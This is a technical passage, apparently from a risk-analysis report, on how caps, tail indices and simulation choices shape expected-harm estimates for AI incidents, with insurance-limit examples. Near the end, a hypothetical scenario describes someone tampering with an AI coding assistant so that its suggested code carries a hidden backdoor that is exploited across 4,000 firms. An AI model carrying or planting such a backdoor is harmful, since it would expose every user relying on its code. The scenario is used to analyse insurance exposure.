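If an estimate instead uses a three-point range to describe individual losses, the choice of distribution matters at least as much as the cap. All the distributions in the next table have a most likely loss of $1 million and a 95th percentile of about $42 million, so an expert's estimates of those two numbers would not be enough to choose between them.

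| Distribution of individual losses | Largest possible loss | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | none | $11.7 million |
| PERT | $93 million | $16.3 million |
| Truncated Pareto, α = 0.8 | $100 billion | $36.0 million |
| Truncated Pareto, α = 0.8 | $100 trillion | $155 million |

The PERT has by far the lowest cap, yet its mean is higher than that of the uncapped lognormal because it places much more probability on mid-sized losses. A low cap alone therefore doesn't show that an estimate is too low. The checker has to refit the same answers with a heavier tail and see whether the mean rises. Under the Pareto with the $100 billion cap, losses above $93 million make up 84% of the mean, and the PERT gives them zero probability.

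### Percentiles that remove the tail

Analysts sometimes discard the extremes of a simulated or recorded distribution, perhaps keeping only the 10th to the 90th percentile, so that a few outliers don't dominate the result. When the tail is heavy, this removes the large losses that make up most of the expected loss. In the running example, the 90th percentile is about $18 million. The losses between the 10th and 90th percentiles average about $3.8 million, compared with $36 million for the full distribution under the $100 billion cap.

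A sensitivity test that varies only the stated cap won't reveal this kind of cap. If the analyst raises the stated cap from $100 billion to $100 trillion and trims again, the average is still $3.8 million, because trimming removes everything above $18 million in both runs. The estimate looks stable only because the stated cap has no effect.

A chart can mislead in the same way even when the underlying calculation includes the tail. Murray and colleagues draw bars at the mean of their simulated harm, with error bars covering the middle half of the results. For the human experts, the mean lies above the error bar, so more than three quarters of the simulated values are below the mean, and a minority of very high values pulls it up. A reader who took the top of the error bar as a bad case would be using a figure below the mean.

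Combining experts' estimates can have a similar effect. The method draws one expert at random for each simulated result, so the overall maximum is the highest upper limit any expert gave. If eight experts put average damage at $1 million and the ninth puts it at $20 million, the combined mean is about $3.1 million, and the ninth expert accounts for 71% of it. Taking the median expert instead would give $1 million and remove the ninth expert's tail. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but an auditor should record which one the analyst made.

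### Assumptions that stand in for a cap

A mathematical model of risk may assume only that certain averages exist, without specifying a severity distribution. Assuming a finite mean rules out any uncapped Pareto tail as heavy as those Chen and Wang report for cyber losses.

A much stronger assumption is that severity has a moment-generating function, meaning that the average of e^(tX) is finite for some positive number t. It follows that

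P(X > x) ≤ E[e^(tX)] × e^(−tx),

so the chance of exceeding x falls at least exponentially. No uncapped Pareto satisfies this, however large its tail index. The lognormal doesn't either, although its mean, variance and all higher moments are finite. The gamma distribution does. Any distribution with a finite cap also satisfies it, so an author who makes this assumption and still describes losses as following a power law has assumed a cap without saying where it is.

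When losses cannot be negative and t is zero or negative, e^(tX) never exceeds 1, so its average always exists. A model that uses only negative values of t therefore doesn't exclude any heavy tail, so the sign of t is worth checking.

Other models explicitly have no cap. They commonly use a generalised Pareto tail above a high threshold. Its shape parameter ξ is the reciprocal of the tail index when ξ is positive, and σ sets the scale. Losses above the threshold exceed it by an average of σ / (1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1. With σ at $10 million, that average is $50 million for a shape of 0.8, $100 million for 0.9 and $200 million for 0.95. At 1 or above, the mean is infinite. If experts choose the shape, a difference of 0.05 that few could justify may double the estimate. Choosing a negative shape also sets a cap, at σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

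### A simulation that ends too soon

When the mean is infinite, a computer simulation will still print a finite one. The largest of n draws, like the largest loss in a record of n incidents, is typically around L × n^(1/α), and the simulation gives no weight to anything larger. In the running example without its cap, 10,000 draws reach about

$1 million × 10,000^1.25 = $100 billion.

The simulation behaves roughly as if losses were capped at $100 billion, so its average will typically be near $36 million, the mean under that cap. A million draws would reach losses of about $32 trillion, and a cap at that level gives a mean of about $122 million. Running the simulation for longer would therefore more than triple the estimate.

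The implicit cap also changes with the random numbers. In 80% of simulations with 10,000 draws, the largest loss would be between $35 billion and $1.7 trillion. Two analysts running identical code could easily report quite different means. More draws would raise both estimates rather than remove the difference, which either analyst might mistake for ordinary noise.

To detect this, a checker can run the simulation with several random seeds, then repeat the runs with ten times as many draws. With a tail index of 0.8 and no cap, the typical average should rise by a factor of about 1.8. If it settles instead, either the mean is finite or a lower cap already limits the draws. The SaferAI method would pass this test because its simulation draws average damages from bounded PERT distributions. That result would confirm that the simulation had run for long enough, but it would not test the tail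 of individual attacks.

### Open-ended categories and severity scores

Surveys and risk matrices usually sort harm into bands, and the top band often has no upper end. Murray and colleagues describe one such method for AI, by Wisakanto and colleagues, with severity levels from marginal to globally catastrophic. Such bands can be useful for ranking risks, but converting the top one into a number introduces a cap.

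Suppose experts give a 1% annual chance to an event that kills more than 1 million people. Counting the event as 1 million deaths, the bottom of the category, gives 10,000 expected deaths a year. Counting it as 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, gives 80 million, which is 8,000 times as many from the same expert estimate.

Spreading the probability across the category with a truncated Pareto avoids choosing a single value, but the mean then depends heavily on the tail index. Between 1 million and 8 billion deaths, an index of 1 gives a mean of about 9 million and an index of 0.5 gives about 89 million. Survey data that include only the probability of the category can't be used to determine which mean is closer to the truth.

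Some categories combine deaths and financial losses. If an event qualifies by killing more than 1 million people or by costing more than $100 billion, then 1 million deaths isn't a lower limit, because a financial disaster could qualify without killing anyone. The legal definitions of catastrophic risk that Anterola and colleagues take from California and New York also combine a number of casualties with an amount of damage, and set no upper limit on either. Before calculating expected deaths, a checker needs to know what probability the experts gave to each way of qualifying.

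Incident databases that score severity from 1 to 5 have the same problem in a less visible form. An average score can never exceed 5, whether the worst incident cost $10 billion or $10 trillion. Converting the scores to dollars requires choosing a value for the open-ended top category. Suppose a score of 1 means a loss of $1 million to $10 million, each further score covers losses ten times larger, and 5 means anything above $10 billion. With a tail index of 0.8 and no cap, about one incident in 1,600 would score 5. Valuing each score at the bottom of its range gives a mean of about $14 million. Changing only the value of a 5, to $100 billion, raises the mean to $71 million.

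### Harm outside the model

A model also limits severity by leaving out scenarios. Murray and colleagues begin with 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and the cyber study models nine scenarios in detail. The authors favour attacks that were common in the past and drop those that seem unrealistic. Murray and colleagues admit that this selection may miss new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with a self-spreading program. They think the bias may be justified because their estimates cover only the next 12 months, in which novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk.

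That defence works better for the number of incidents than for their harm, because a novel attack can be a tiny share of incidents but a large share of expected harm if it is severe enough. Raising the cap on the existing scenarios doesn't account for an omitted scenario, which still has a probability of zero in the estimate. The checker has to add it as a separate term. An omitted scenario with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance and a cost of $1 trillion would add $1 billion a year to expected harm.

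The unit can also exclude harm. The SaferAI cyber models count only economic damage, although SaferAI notes that attacks on critical infrastructure may kill people. Anterola and colleagues use a $500 billion total that includes organisations' spending on defence but leaves out reputational damage and intellectual property theft.

Sometimes the analyst measures a substitute for the harm, and the substitute has its own cap. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) discusses AI systems that misuse personal data. The harm to the people concerned is hard to measure, so Enríquez proposes studying how data protection authorities decide on sanctions, since they have to judge that harm anyway. But the European Union's data protection law limits a company's fine to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1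 billion, a severity term based on fines stops at €40 million, whether the system exposed the records of ten thousand people or a hundred million. That limit is sensible for estimating the company's possible fines but not for estimating the harm to everyone else.

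## Estimating the tail from loss records and testing for a cap

After finding the tail index and the cap behind an estimate, a checker can ask whether any data support them. A record of past losses can narrow down the tail index, though often not by enough. It can reveal a cap only if the losses have already come close to it.

### Fitting the tail index

If losses above the threshold L follow a Pareto distribution, the logarithm of x/L follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The usual estimate of α is therefore one divided by the average logarithm:

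α = n / [ln(x₁/L) + ln(x₂/L) + … + ln(xₙ/L)].

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of α that makes the recorded losses most probable. Clark applies it to the 21 earthquakes between 1900 and 2011 that killed at least 20,000 people. The average logarithm is 1.11, so α is 0.90. The standard error is roughly α/√n, or 0.20 here.

The analyst has to choose the threshold L so that the fit excludes smaller losses that don't follow the power law but still has enough losses to work with. Analysts usually repeat the estimate at many thresholds and look for a range where it stays roughly constant. The next table shows these estimates for the earthquakes and for Clark's other example, US weather disasters that cost at least $5 billion. Clark gives the estimates at the lowest thresholds, and the others follow from his data.

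| Record | Threshold | Events | Estimated α | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 20,000 deaths | 21 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Earthquakes | 50,000 deaths | 11 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Earthquakes | 100,000 deaths | 6 | 1.50 | 0.61 |
| US weather | $5 billion | 36 | 1.11 | 0.19 |
| US weather | $10 billion | 18 | 1.27 | 0.30 |
| US weather | $15 billion | 12 | 1.38 | 0.40 |

Both estimates rise with the threshold, and a cap would produce this pattern because it makes the largest losses rarer than the power law predicts. But the standard errors grow so fast that chance could easily explain either rise.

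Many analysts instead fit the generalised Pareto distribution described earlier, whose shape parameter ξ equals 1/α for a heavy tail. Because ξ can also be zero or negative, the fit can show that the tail isn't heavy. This flexibility makes the estimate less precise, with a standard error for ξ of about (1 + ξ)/√n in large samples. With 100 losses and a true α of 0.8, two standard errors either side of ξ = 1.25 correspond to values of α between about 0.59 and 1.25. This range includes α = 1, so an analyst with such a record couldn't tell whether the uncapped mean is finite.

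### What the error does to the mean

The simple Pareto fit is more precise, provided that the power law holds from L upwards. In the running example, with 100 incidents above $1 million and an estimated α near 0.8, the standard error of α is 0.08, so two standard errors either side give a range from 0.64 to 0.96. The table shows mean severity in millions of dollars.

| Cap H | α = 0.64 | α = 0.80 | α = 0.96 | Highest mean ÷ lowest |
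|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 | 12 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| $100 billion | 110 | 36 | 14 | 7.9 |
| $100 trillion | 1,347 | 155 | 26 | 52 |

With the $100 billion cap, expected harm could be from about $140 million to $1.1 billion a year, even if the analyst knows the cap exactly. Collecting 400 incidents instead of 100 would halve the standard error and narrow the range for mean harm per incident to between $22 million and $62 million, but it would take 40 years at 10 incidents a year.

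Underestimating α also changes the mean more than overestimating it by the same amount. Under the $100 billion cap, an estimate of α 0.16 too low adds about $74 million to the mean, while one 0.16 too high removes only $22 million. An unbiased estimate of α can therefore lead to estimates of the mean that are too high on average.

Banks have the same difficulty with operational losses. In 2014, rules required the largest US banks to hold enough capital to cover a year of losses so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. In *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness*, Opdyke (2014) gives an example in which the correct capital is $391 million. Across 1,000 simulated loss records, the standard method's estimates averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of $834 million. The simulated losses were independent and identically distributed,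 which real losses rarely are. Opdyke proposes a correction that removes most of the upward bias and some of the variability.

### Why maximum likelihood cannot find the cap

It might seem natural to estimate the cap H in the same way as α, by choosing the value that makes the recorded losses most probable. For a truncated Pareto, the probability density of the whole record is the uncapped density divided by

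[1 − (L/H)^α]^n.

For any given α, lowering H makes this divisor smaller and the recorded losses more probable. H can't be below the largest recorded loss, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the cap is always equal to that loss. As Clark points out, this estimate gives zero probability to anything worse than what has already occurred, so it doesn't help someone who believes that worse events are possible.

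In the running example, a typical record of 100 incidents has a largest loss of about $316 million. With α held at 0.8, a cap at that amount gives a mean of $8.7 million, less than a quarter of the $36 million under the $100 billion cap. The evidence for the lower cap is slight, since the record is only 2.7 times as probable under that cap as under no cap. The record is about 1% more probable under a $100 billion cap than under no cap, so the losses give almost no reason to prefer one of these two over the other.

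The problem remains when the tail fades out gradually. *Estimation of the upper cutoff parameter for the tapered Pareto distribution*, a paper on earthquake sizes, finds that maximum-likelihood estimates of the point where the tail fades are substantially biased, and offers alternative estimators.

### Testing whether a cap exists

A more modest aim is to find out whether the record contains any sign of a cap. Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska (2006), in *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution*, worked out the maximum-likelihood fit for a truncated Pareto, including a version that uses only the largest observations. They also gave a test, which Clark restates as a formula. It starts from the assumption that there is no cap and asks how surprising it is that the largest loss, M, is no larger. The p-value is approximately

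p = exp[−n × (L/M)^α],

where α is the estimate without a cap. The quantity n × (L/M)^α is the number of losses that an uncapped Pareto would be expected to produce above M, and p is the chance of seeing none. A small p, conventionally below 0.05, is evidence against the uncapped Pareto.

For the earthquakes, M is 316,000 deaths (Haiti in 2010). The uncapped fit predicts 1.75 deadlier earthquakes, and the chance of seeing none, p, is 17%. For the weather disasters, M is the $146 billion cost of Hurricane Katrina. The uncapped fit predicts 0.84 costlier disasters, and p is 43%. Neither result rules out an uncapped tail. Clark warns that a large p-value doesn't show that the tail is uncapped, and that a small one would show that the uncapped Pareto fits badly, but not where the cap is or whether a truncated Pareto is the right replacement.

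The formula also shows how much data the test needs. If a cap H exists, M can't exceed it, so the predicted number of larger losses is at least n × (L/H)^α. For p to fall below 0.05, this number must be at least 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Reliable detection therefore requires about

n = 3 × (H/L)^α

incidents. In the running example, that gives:

| True cap | Incidents needed | Years at 10 incidents a year |
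|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | about 750 | 75 |
| $100 billion | about 30,000 | 3,000 |
| $100 trillion | about 7.5 million | 750,000 |

The test sometimes detects the cap in smaller records by luck. With a $100 billion cap, it would do so in 37% of records with 20,000 incidents and 14% of records with 10,000. With 100 incidents, it would report a cap in 5.05% of records if the cap exists and in 5% if it doesn't, so the result would provide almost no evidence about whether there is a cap.

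The test is even weaker when the cap is close to the threshold, because the cap then noticeably raises the estimate of α from the uncapped model. This makes the fitted tail thinner, so the absence of larger losses is less surprising.

### Methods that work with or without a cap

Analysts often don't know whether a tail is truncated, so Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015) developed estimates of extreme losses for both cases in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*. Their method uses an estimate of the odds that a loss from the uncapped distribution would exceed the cap. If the estimate is zero or negative, the analyst sets it to zero and the method reduces to an ordinary uncapped fit.

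Those odds are about 1 in 10,000 in the running example with a $100 billion cap, so truncation removes an average of 0.01 incidents from a record of 100. No method can recover much from an effect that small. *Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions* (2014) treats this situation as bordering on the uncapped case.

A nearby cap is easier to see on a plot of the logarithms of the losses against the values expected under an exponential distribution. A Pareto tail gives a straight line with slope 1/α, and a cap makes the line bend downwards at the top. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* shows such a bend in Germany's annual flood losses from 1980 to 2013, measured as a percentage of the value of the country's buildings. The line is straight at first, then bends downwards across the 15 worst years. The estimated maximum is 0.28% of building value in a year.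 A cap is also physically plausible here, because a flood can reach only some of the buildings.

The same survey gives a test that uses all the losses above the threshold, not just the largest. For each loss, the test calculates the probability of a larger one under the fitted uncapped Pareto. These probabilities average about one half if the fit is right, and a cap lowers the average. For Clark's earthquakes the average is 0.46 and p is about 0.15, so this test doesn't detect a cap either.

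*Fitting tails affected by truncation* (2016) extends the approach beyond Pareto-type tails and reports that its estimates mostly compare well with the best alternatives even when the tail isn't truncated. An analyst who suspects a cap therefore loses little by using such a method, but it still won't provide much information about a cap far beyond the data.

### Fitting the cap and the tail index together

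Clark still estimates a cap for the earthquakes, although the test was inconclusive. He chooses H and α so that the fitted model's average logarithm of a loss and its expected logarithm of the largest of 21 losses both match the data. The largest loss in a sample normally falls short of the cap, so the estimated cap of 437,171 deaths is 38% above the largest recorded toll, in Haiti. The tail index drops from 0.90 to 0.57.

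The estimate of α drops when the model includes a cap because either a cap or a thin tail can explain why the record contains fewer enormous earthquakes than a very heavy tail would produce. Without a cap, α has to be fairly high to account for the shortage. Once a cap accounts for some of it, the rest of the data suggest a heavier tail, and so a lower α.

An analyst who takes α from one fit and the cap from another can therefore get a badly wrong mean. The third column of the next table uses an α refitted for each cap. In the last two columns, α is fixed at Clark's uncapped and capped estimates.

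| Cap (deaths) | Refitted α | Mean with refitted α | Mean with α = 0.90 | Mean with α = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316,000 | 0.43 | 83,000 | 62,000 | 76,000 |
| 437,171 | 0.57 | 89,000 | 69,000 | 89,000 |
| 1 million | 0.75 | 105,000 | 89,000 | 130,000 |
| 10 million | 0.88 | 164,000 | 156,000 | 367,000 |

The recorded average is about 90,000 deaths. Combining Clark's cap with the uncapped index gives a mean of 69,000, which is 23% lower. Combining his capped index with a cap of 10 million gives 367,000, more than twice the mean from refitting α with that cap. Refitting also makes the mean less sensitive to the cap. Raising the cap from 316,000 to 10 million doubles the mean if α is refitted, but multiplies it by almost five if α stays at 0.57. Anyone who borrows a published tail index therefore needs to know whether it was fitted with a cap, and which one.

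The estimated cap is uncertain. With α refitted, a cap of 1 million deaths makes Clark's 21 figures only about 3.5 times less probable than a cap of 437,171 does, which is not enough to exclude the higher cap. Applying the formulas in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* to the same data gives a cap of roughly 410,000. Both methods extrapolate a short distance from the same largest loss, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

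For the weather disasters, Clark's method gives a cap of $480 billion, more than three times the cost of Katrina. The tail index changes only from 1.11 to 1.07 because the cap is far beyond most of the data. He advises comparing any such estimate with known physical limits. If an estimate doesn't match one, he would treat it as a lower bound on the largest possible loss.

### Evidence from cyber and bank losses

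No AI loss record is long enough for these methods, so analysts look to other kinds of loss. The table takes tail index ranges for three of these kinds and applies them to the running example, which has a $1 million threshold and a $100 billion cap. The ranges for cyber and bank losses come from the survey by Chen and Wang described earlier. The range for marine liability claims (legal claims arising from shipping) is converted from the range of ξ in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*.

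| Kind of loss | Tail index α | Mean severity in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | $149 million to $71 million |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 | $71 million to $5.4 million |
| Marine liability claims, by number of claims fitted | 0.91 to 1.25 | $18 million to $4.7 million |

The choice of comparison changes the mean by a factor of about 30. Cyber losses are the most natural comparison for harm from AI-assisted hacking, but harm from a defective medical or legal adviser built on an AI model may have more in common with liability claims. The marine range shows only how the estimate changes as the analyst includes more or fewer of the large claims in one data set, and doesn't include sampling error.

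Banks' operational losses have attracted particular attention because a single loss can be enormous. Peters, Targino and Shevchenko (2013), in *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations*, list losses of £1.3 billion at Barings in 1995, $2.6 billion at Sumitomo in 1996 and €4.9 billion at Société Générale in 2008. These examples show that very large losses happen, but estimating α also requires all the smaller losses above the threshold. A list of famous disasters, such as most press collections of AI incidents, leaves out many of those smaller losses and so makes the tail look heavier than it is.

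Specialists disagree about what to do when the fitted index is below 1. Chen and Wang would keep the infinite-mean model if it fits best. Opdyke doesn't rule out such models, and requires his method to work whether the mean is infinite or close to it. The case for caution is that a fitted index below 1 may be due to chance in the sample, as it could be for four of the business lines in the bank study described earlier. With a cap, expected harm changes smoothly as the index passes 1. Under the $100 billion cap, the mean is $12.7 million at α = 0.98 and $10.5 million at α = 1.02.

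Analysts of bank losses also have to decide which losses to group together. Opdyke explains that the standard classification has eight business lines and seven event types, making 56 groups. Small groups contain similar losses but little data, while large groups mix losses with different tails.

Fitting a single Pareto to a mix of different kinds of incident can understate the mean loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose 90% of AI incidents above $1 million have a tail index of 1.5 and the other 10% have an index of 0.7. A single Pareto fitted to all of them has an index of about 1.35 and, with a $100 billion cap, a mean of $3.8 million. The true mean with the same cap is $9.8 million, nearly three quarters of which comes from the rarer kind of incident. Refitting above $16 million, where the two kinds are equally common, would lower the estimated index to about 0.95 and show that a single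 Pareto does not fit the whole range, but only about 3% of the incidents are large enough to use in that fit.

Trout and colleagues give reasons to expect such mixtures in AI. An agent that writes code inside a start-up poses a different risk from a voice agent that gives customers financial advice, and two similar voice agents may have very different safeguards.

### Whether AI losses follow a power law

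There is almost no direct evidence on AI losses. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing insurance for AI agents from logs of the agents' actions, and note that no history of settled claims for these agents exists yet. They used 10,037 cyber incidents to check that their categories covered the ways losses arise, but had only 31 public cases to set the scale in dollars. Even if those 31 were a random sample from a Pareto tail with α = 0.8, the two-standard-error range for α would run from 0.51 to 1.09. Under the $100 billion cap, the mean could then be anywhere from about $8 million to $290 million. Xu and colleagues calculate mean severity for their simulated portfolio with the formula for a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, but their results don't test this assumption about the tail.

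Without data, some researchers argue from how AI systems might fail. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) considers a system controlled by a fluctuating quantity, such as the computing power available to it or the intensity of attacks on it. The loss is zero while this quantity stays below a critical value, but above that value the system jumps to a different state and does harm. Perrier argues that the resulting losses have a Pareto-like tail.

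Whether they do depends on how the loss varies with d, the distance past the critical value. Suppose first that the loss is proportional to d^(−k), so the worst outcomes occur just past the critical value. The loss then exceeds y only if d is smaller than an amount proportional to y^(−1/k). If the controlling quantity is about equally likely to land anywhere in that small region, the chance of exceeding y is also proportional to y^(−1/k). This is a Pareto tail with index 1/k, which is 0.8 when k = 1.25.

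If the loss is instead proportional to d^k, catastrophic losses happen only when the controlling quantity goes far beyond the critical value, so the tail depends on how likely that is. If k = 1 and the probability of large values of that quantity falls exponentially, the losses have an exponential tail, which isn't heavy. The losses have a Pareto tail only if the controlling quantity has one.

Perrier's proof mixes these cases. It assumes that the distance shrinks towards zero as the loss grows, but later uses a formula in which the distance grows with the loss. The paper's main example, in which the jump grows with the square root of the distance, is also a case where a heavy tail needs a heavy-tailed input. Perrier accepts that other tails are possible, calls the model a toy and notes the lack of empirical data on AI risk. The argument shows one way heavy-tailed AI losses could arise, but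 it doesn't show that they do or what the index would be.

Trout and colleagues base their case for "thickening tails" on the growing stakes of AI use and do not estimate a tail index. Besides the incidents mentioned earlier, they cite wrongful-death lawsuits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, and models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in all major operating systems.

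Larger losses don't by themselves imply a heavier tail. If every loss doubled while α stayed at 0.8, the number of incidents above $1 million would rise by 74%, but their sizes would follow the same Pareto distribution as before. To show that the tail had become heavier, an analyst would have to find that the estimated α had fallen. Trout and colleagues also say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, a pace that would increase it eightfold in a year. An analyst who waits ten years for 100 incidents would therefore be fitting one curve to the failures of very different systems.

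A more basic objection to fitting a power law is that small incidents and extinction may have different causes, in which case no single curve would describe both. Some people who worry about AI expect the worst outcome to be nearly all-or-nothing, with an AI system much more capable than humans either staying under control or killing everyone.

A power law can be inconsistent with such a belief. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to AI killing everyone within ten years. With a tail index of 0.8, the chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity would be 6.3 times as high, or 32%. The chance of one that kills at least a hundredth would be 199%, which is impossible. If the same person thinks the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity is only 6%, they are assuming an index of about 0.08 over that range, far below any index found in the loss data.

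The objection is strongest for a loss of control over highly capable AI and much weaker for accidents and misuse, which could plausibly cause harm of any size in between. Trout and colleagues compare the smaller AI catastrophes with the CrowdStrike software failure of 2024, which cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars. They compare AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of control with the attacks of 11 September 2001, at about $150 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic, at about $20 trillion. A power law might describe much of that range reasonably well even if it is not useful for estimating the risk of extinction.

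Clark's advice for natural disasters, to model events separately when they differ in kind and not just in size, also applies here. In the running example without a cap, losses above $100 trillion would occur about once in 250,000 years. An analyst who believes that a separate kind of AI catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of costing $100 trillion should add $100 billion a year to expected harm. Raising the cap on ordinary incidents from $100 billion to $100 trillion would then increase the total by only about 1%. If the chance is one in a million, the separate term is $100 million a year, and the same change in the cap more than triples the total. The analyst can't use the loss record to choose between those two probabilities, because it contains no events of that kind.

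## Choosing a cap from outside the data

Loss records rarely show where the cap lies, so the analyst has to take it from another source, such as a contract, a balance sheet or a population count. The right cap depends on whose losses the estimate counts and in what unit. An insurer pricing one policy and a government weighing harm to the whole world can use the same incidents and tail index, yet correctly choose caps that differ by a factor of ten million.

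### Candidates for the cap

A policy limit is the easiest cap to find because the contract states it. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS, specialist insurers sell AI cover with limits of up to $25 million or $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly arranged cover of up to $300 million.

For a company, the cap is roughly what it can pay before it goes bankrupt. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets are too small to cover its possible liabilities. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists being judgment-proof among the reasons companies may take too little care, since harm beyond their assets costs them nothing extra.

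An estimate for a whole country, or for the world, needs a much higher cap. In 2026, US households own about $180 trillion after debts, and households worldwide own about $500 trillion.

The table applies these limits to the running example. Losses above an insurer's or a company's limit still happen but cost it only the limit, so the first three rows count each one as equal to the limit. The last two rows use truncation, which treats larger losses as impossible.

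| Whose loss | Cap | Mean loss per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer of one business | $50 million | $6.9 million |
| Insurers of a large AI developer | $300 million | $11.6 million |
| Company with $10 billion of assets | $10 billion | $27.5 million |
| US households | $180 trillion | $175 million |
| Households worldwide | $500 trillion | $216 million |

Raising the cap from US wealth to world wealth increases the mean by less than a quarter, but using the company's loss in place of the world's would understate the mean almost eightfold. Deciding whose loss counts is therefore more important than getting an exact figure for wealth.

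The share of expected harm that a judgment-proof company ignores also depends on the cap used for society as a whole. Assuming it is liable for all the harm, the company with $10 billion of assets would bear about 74% of the expected harm if no incident can cost more than $100 billion, but about 18% if the cap is $100 trillion.

Harm in dollars can exceed world wealth. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so an event that reduced it by 10% for 50 years would cost $600 trillion before discounting, more than all household wealth. The limit is much higher if deaths are given a dollar value. US regulators value a statistical life at around $13 million, which would put the death of everyone alive at about $108,000 trillion. With that cap, the mean in the running example would be about $640 million, three times the mean under the world wealth cap.

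### Deaths and future generations

If the unit is deaths, the living population sets a firmer limit of about 8.3 billion. But some estimates also count the people who would never be born if humanity died out, which removes that limit. If the population stayed near 8 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 million people would be born each year. Extinction would then prevent 100 trillion lives over the next million years, or 100,000 trillion over the next billion. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing a life harms anyone, and an analyst who thinks it doesn't can keep the cap at 8.3 billion.

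Anyone who counts future people has another reason to give extinction a separate term, equal to its probability times the number of lives lost, instead of extending the power law to a higher cap. A disaster that kills a billion people leaves survivors who can have descendants, but extinction prevents all later generations, so the loss jumps at the very top of the scale.

Suppose the chance of extinction is one in a million each year. If only living people count, this term is 8,300 expected deaths a year. If future people count too, it becomes 100 million lives a year if humanity would otherwise have lasted a million years, and 100 billion if it would have lasted a billion. Doubling the assumed number of future people doubles the term, whereas doubling the $100 billion cap in the running example raised the mean by only 17%.

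If the number of future people has no limit, any nonzero chance of extinction gives infinite expected harm, so a policy that leaves a one-in-ten chance of extinction looks no worse than one that leaves a one-in-a-billion chance. An analyst can make the expected harm finite by assuming a yearly risk that humanity dies out from some other cause. If that risk is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of future births is about 100 billion, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the number is about 10 trillion.

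### A bound that needs no probability

Insurers can avoid some of these problems because they set the limits on their own policies. The reinsurer Gen Re illustrated this in August 2026 with a hypothetical insurer that has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, and collects $150 million a year in premiums. Ordinary incidents predictably produce about 200 claims a year averaging $250,000, or $50 million in total.

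Now suppose that 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and somebody tampers with its underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. Nothing like this appears in the insurer's records, and Gen Re regards its probability as impossible to estimate. But if an attacker used the backdoor against all 4,000 firms at once, the insurer could not pay more than

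4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion.

The bound equals about 53 years of premiums. If the policies limit losses from a shared software supplier to $100,000 each, it falls to $400 million, or 267% of one year's premiums. Adding ordinary claims brings the total to 300%. Reinsurers that take a fixed share of an insurer's business often cap what they pay at around that level. An insurer that doesn't know which customers share a supplier can still calculate a bound of $1 billion by multiplying the $100,000 limit by all 10,000 policies.

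The calculation uses only counts and contract terms, so an error about the tail can't affect it. It doesn't give an expected loss, so the insurer still needs to estimate the probability of the worst case to decide whether its premiums are high enough, but that estimate can be much rougher. After ordinary claims, the insurer has $100 million a year left, ignoring its expenses. With the full limits, it breaks even only if the worst case happens less than once in 80 years. With the sub-limit, once in four years would be rare enough. An underwriter might reasonably be confident that the worst case is rarer than once in four years without knowing whether it is rarer than once in 80.

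The bound applies to one event from one source. An attack through a supplier that the insurer hasn't identified could affect more than 4,000 policies, and two events in a year could cost twice the bound.

### Who bears the harm above the limit

The sub-limit lowers the insurer's bound by $7.6 billion but doesn't make the backdoor less harmful. Suppose the attack costs each of the 4,000 firms $3 million, or $12 billion altogether. With the full limits, the insurer pays $8 billion and the firms bear $4 billion. With the sub-limit, the firms bear $11.6 billion, or 97% of the total. Their customers may have losses too.

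Many US insurers want the option of paying nothing for AI-related claims. More than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, CSIS reports, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. One insurer's proposed wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. But an approved exclusion isn't necessarily in force. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

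Much existing insurance cover is ambiguous about AI losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. It finds that older policies often neither mention AI nor exclude it, so whether the insurer pays may depend on how a court describes the loss. An analyst therefore can't always determine the insurer's cap from the policy.

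Even insurers that want to sell AI cover have reason to keep limits low. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, points to very large possible losses and the difficulty of checking how customers manage AI.

OpenAI's standard business terms, as CSIS quotes them, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a business with too little insurance may be unable to recover the rest of its loss from the developer. Other developers offer comparable terms. These terms make an exception for intellectual property claims. Suppose one of the firms in the Gen Re case pays $200,000 a year for the coding assistant. Of its $3 million loss, it could recover at most $100,000 from the insurer and $200,000 from the developer, leaving it to bear at least 90% of the loss.

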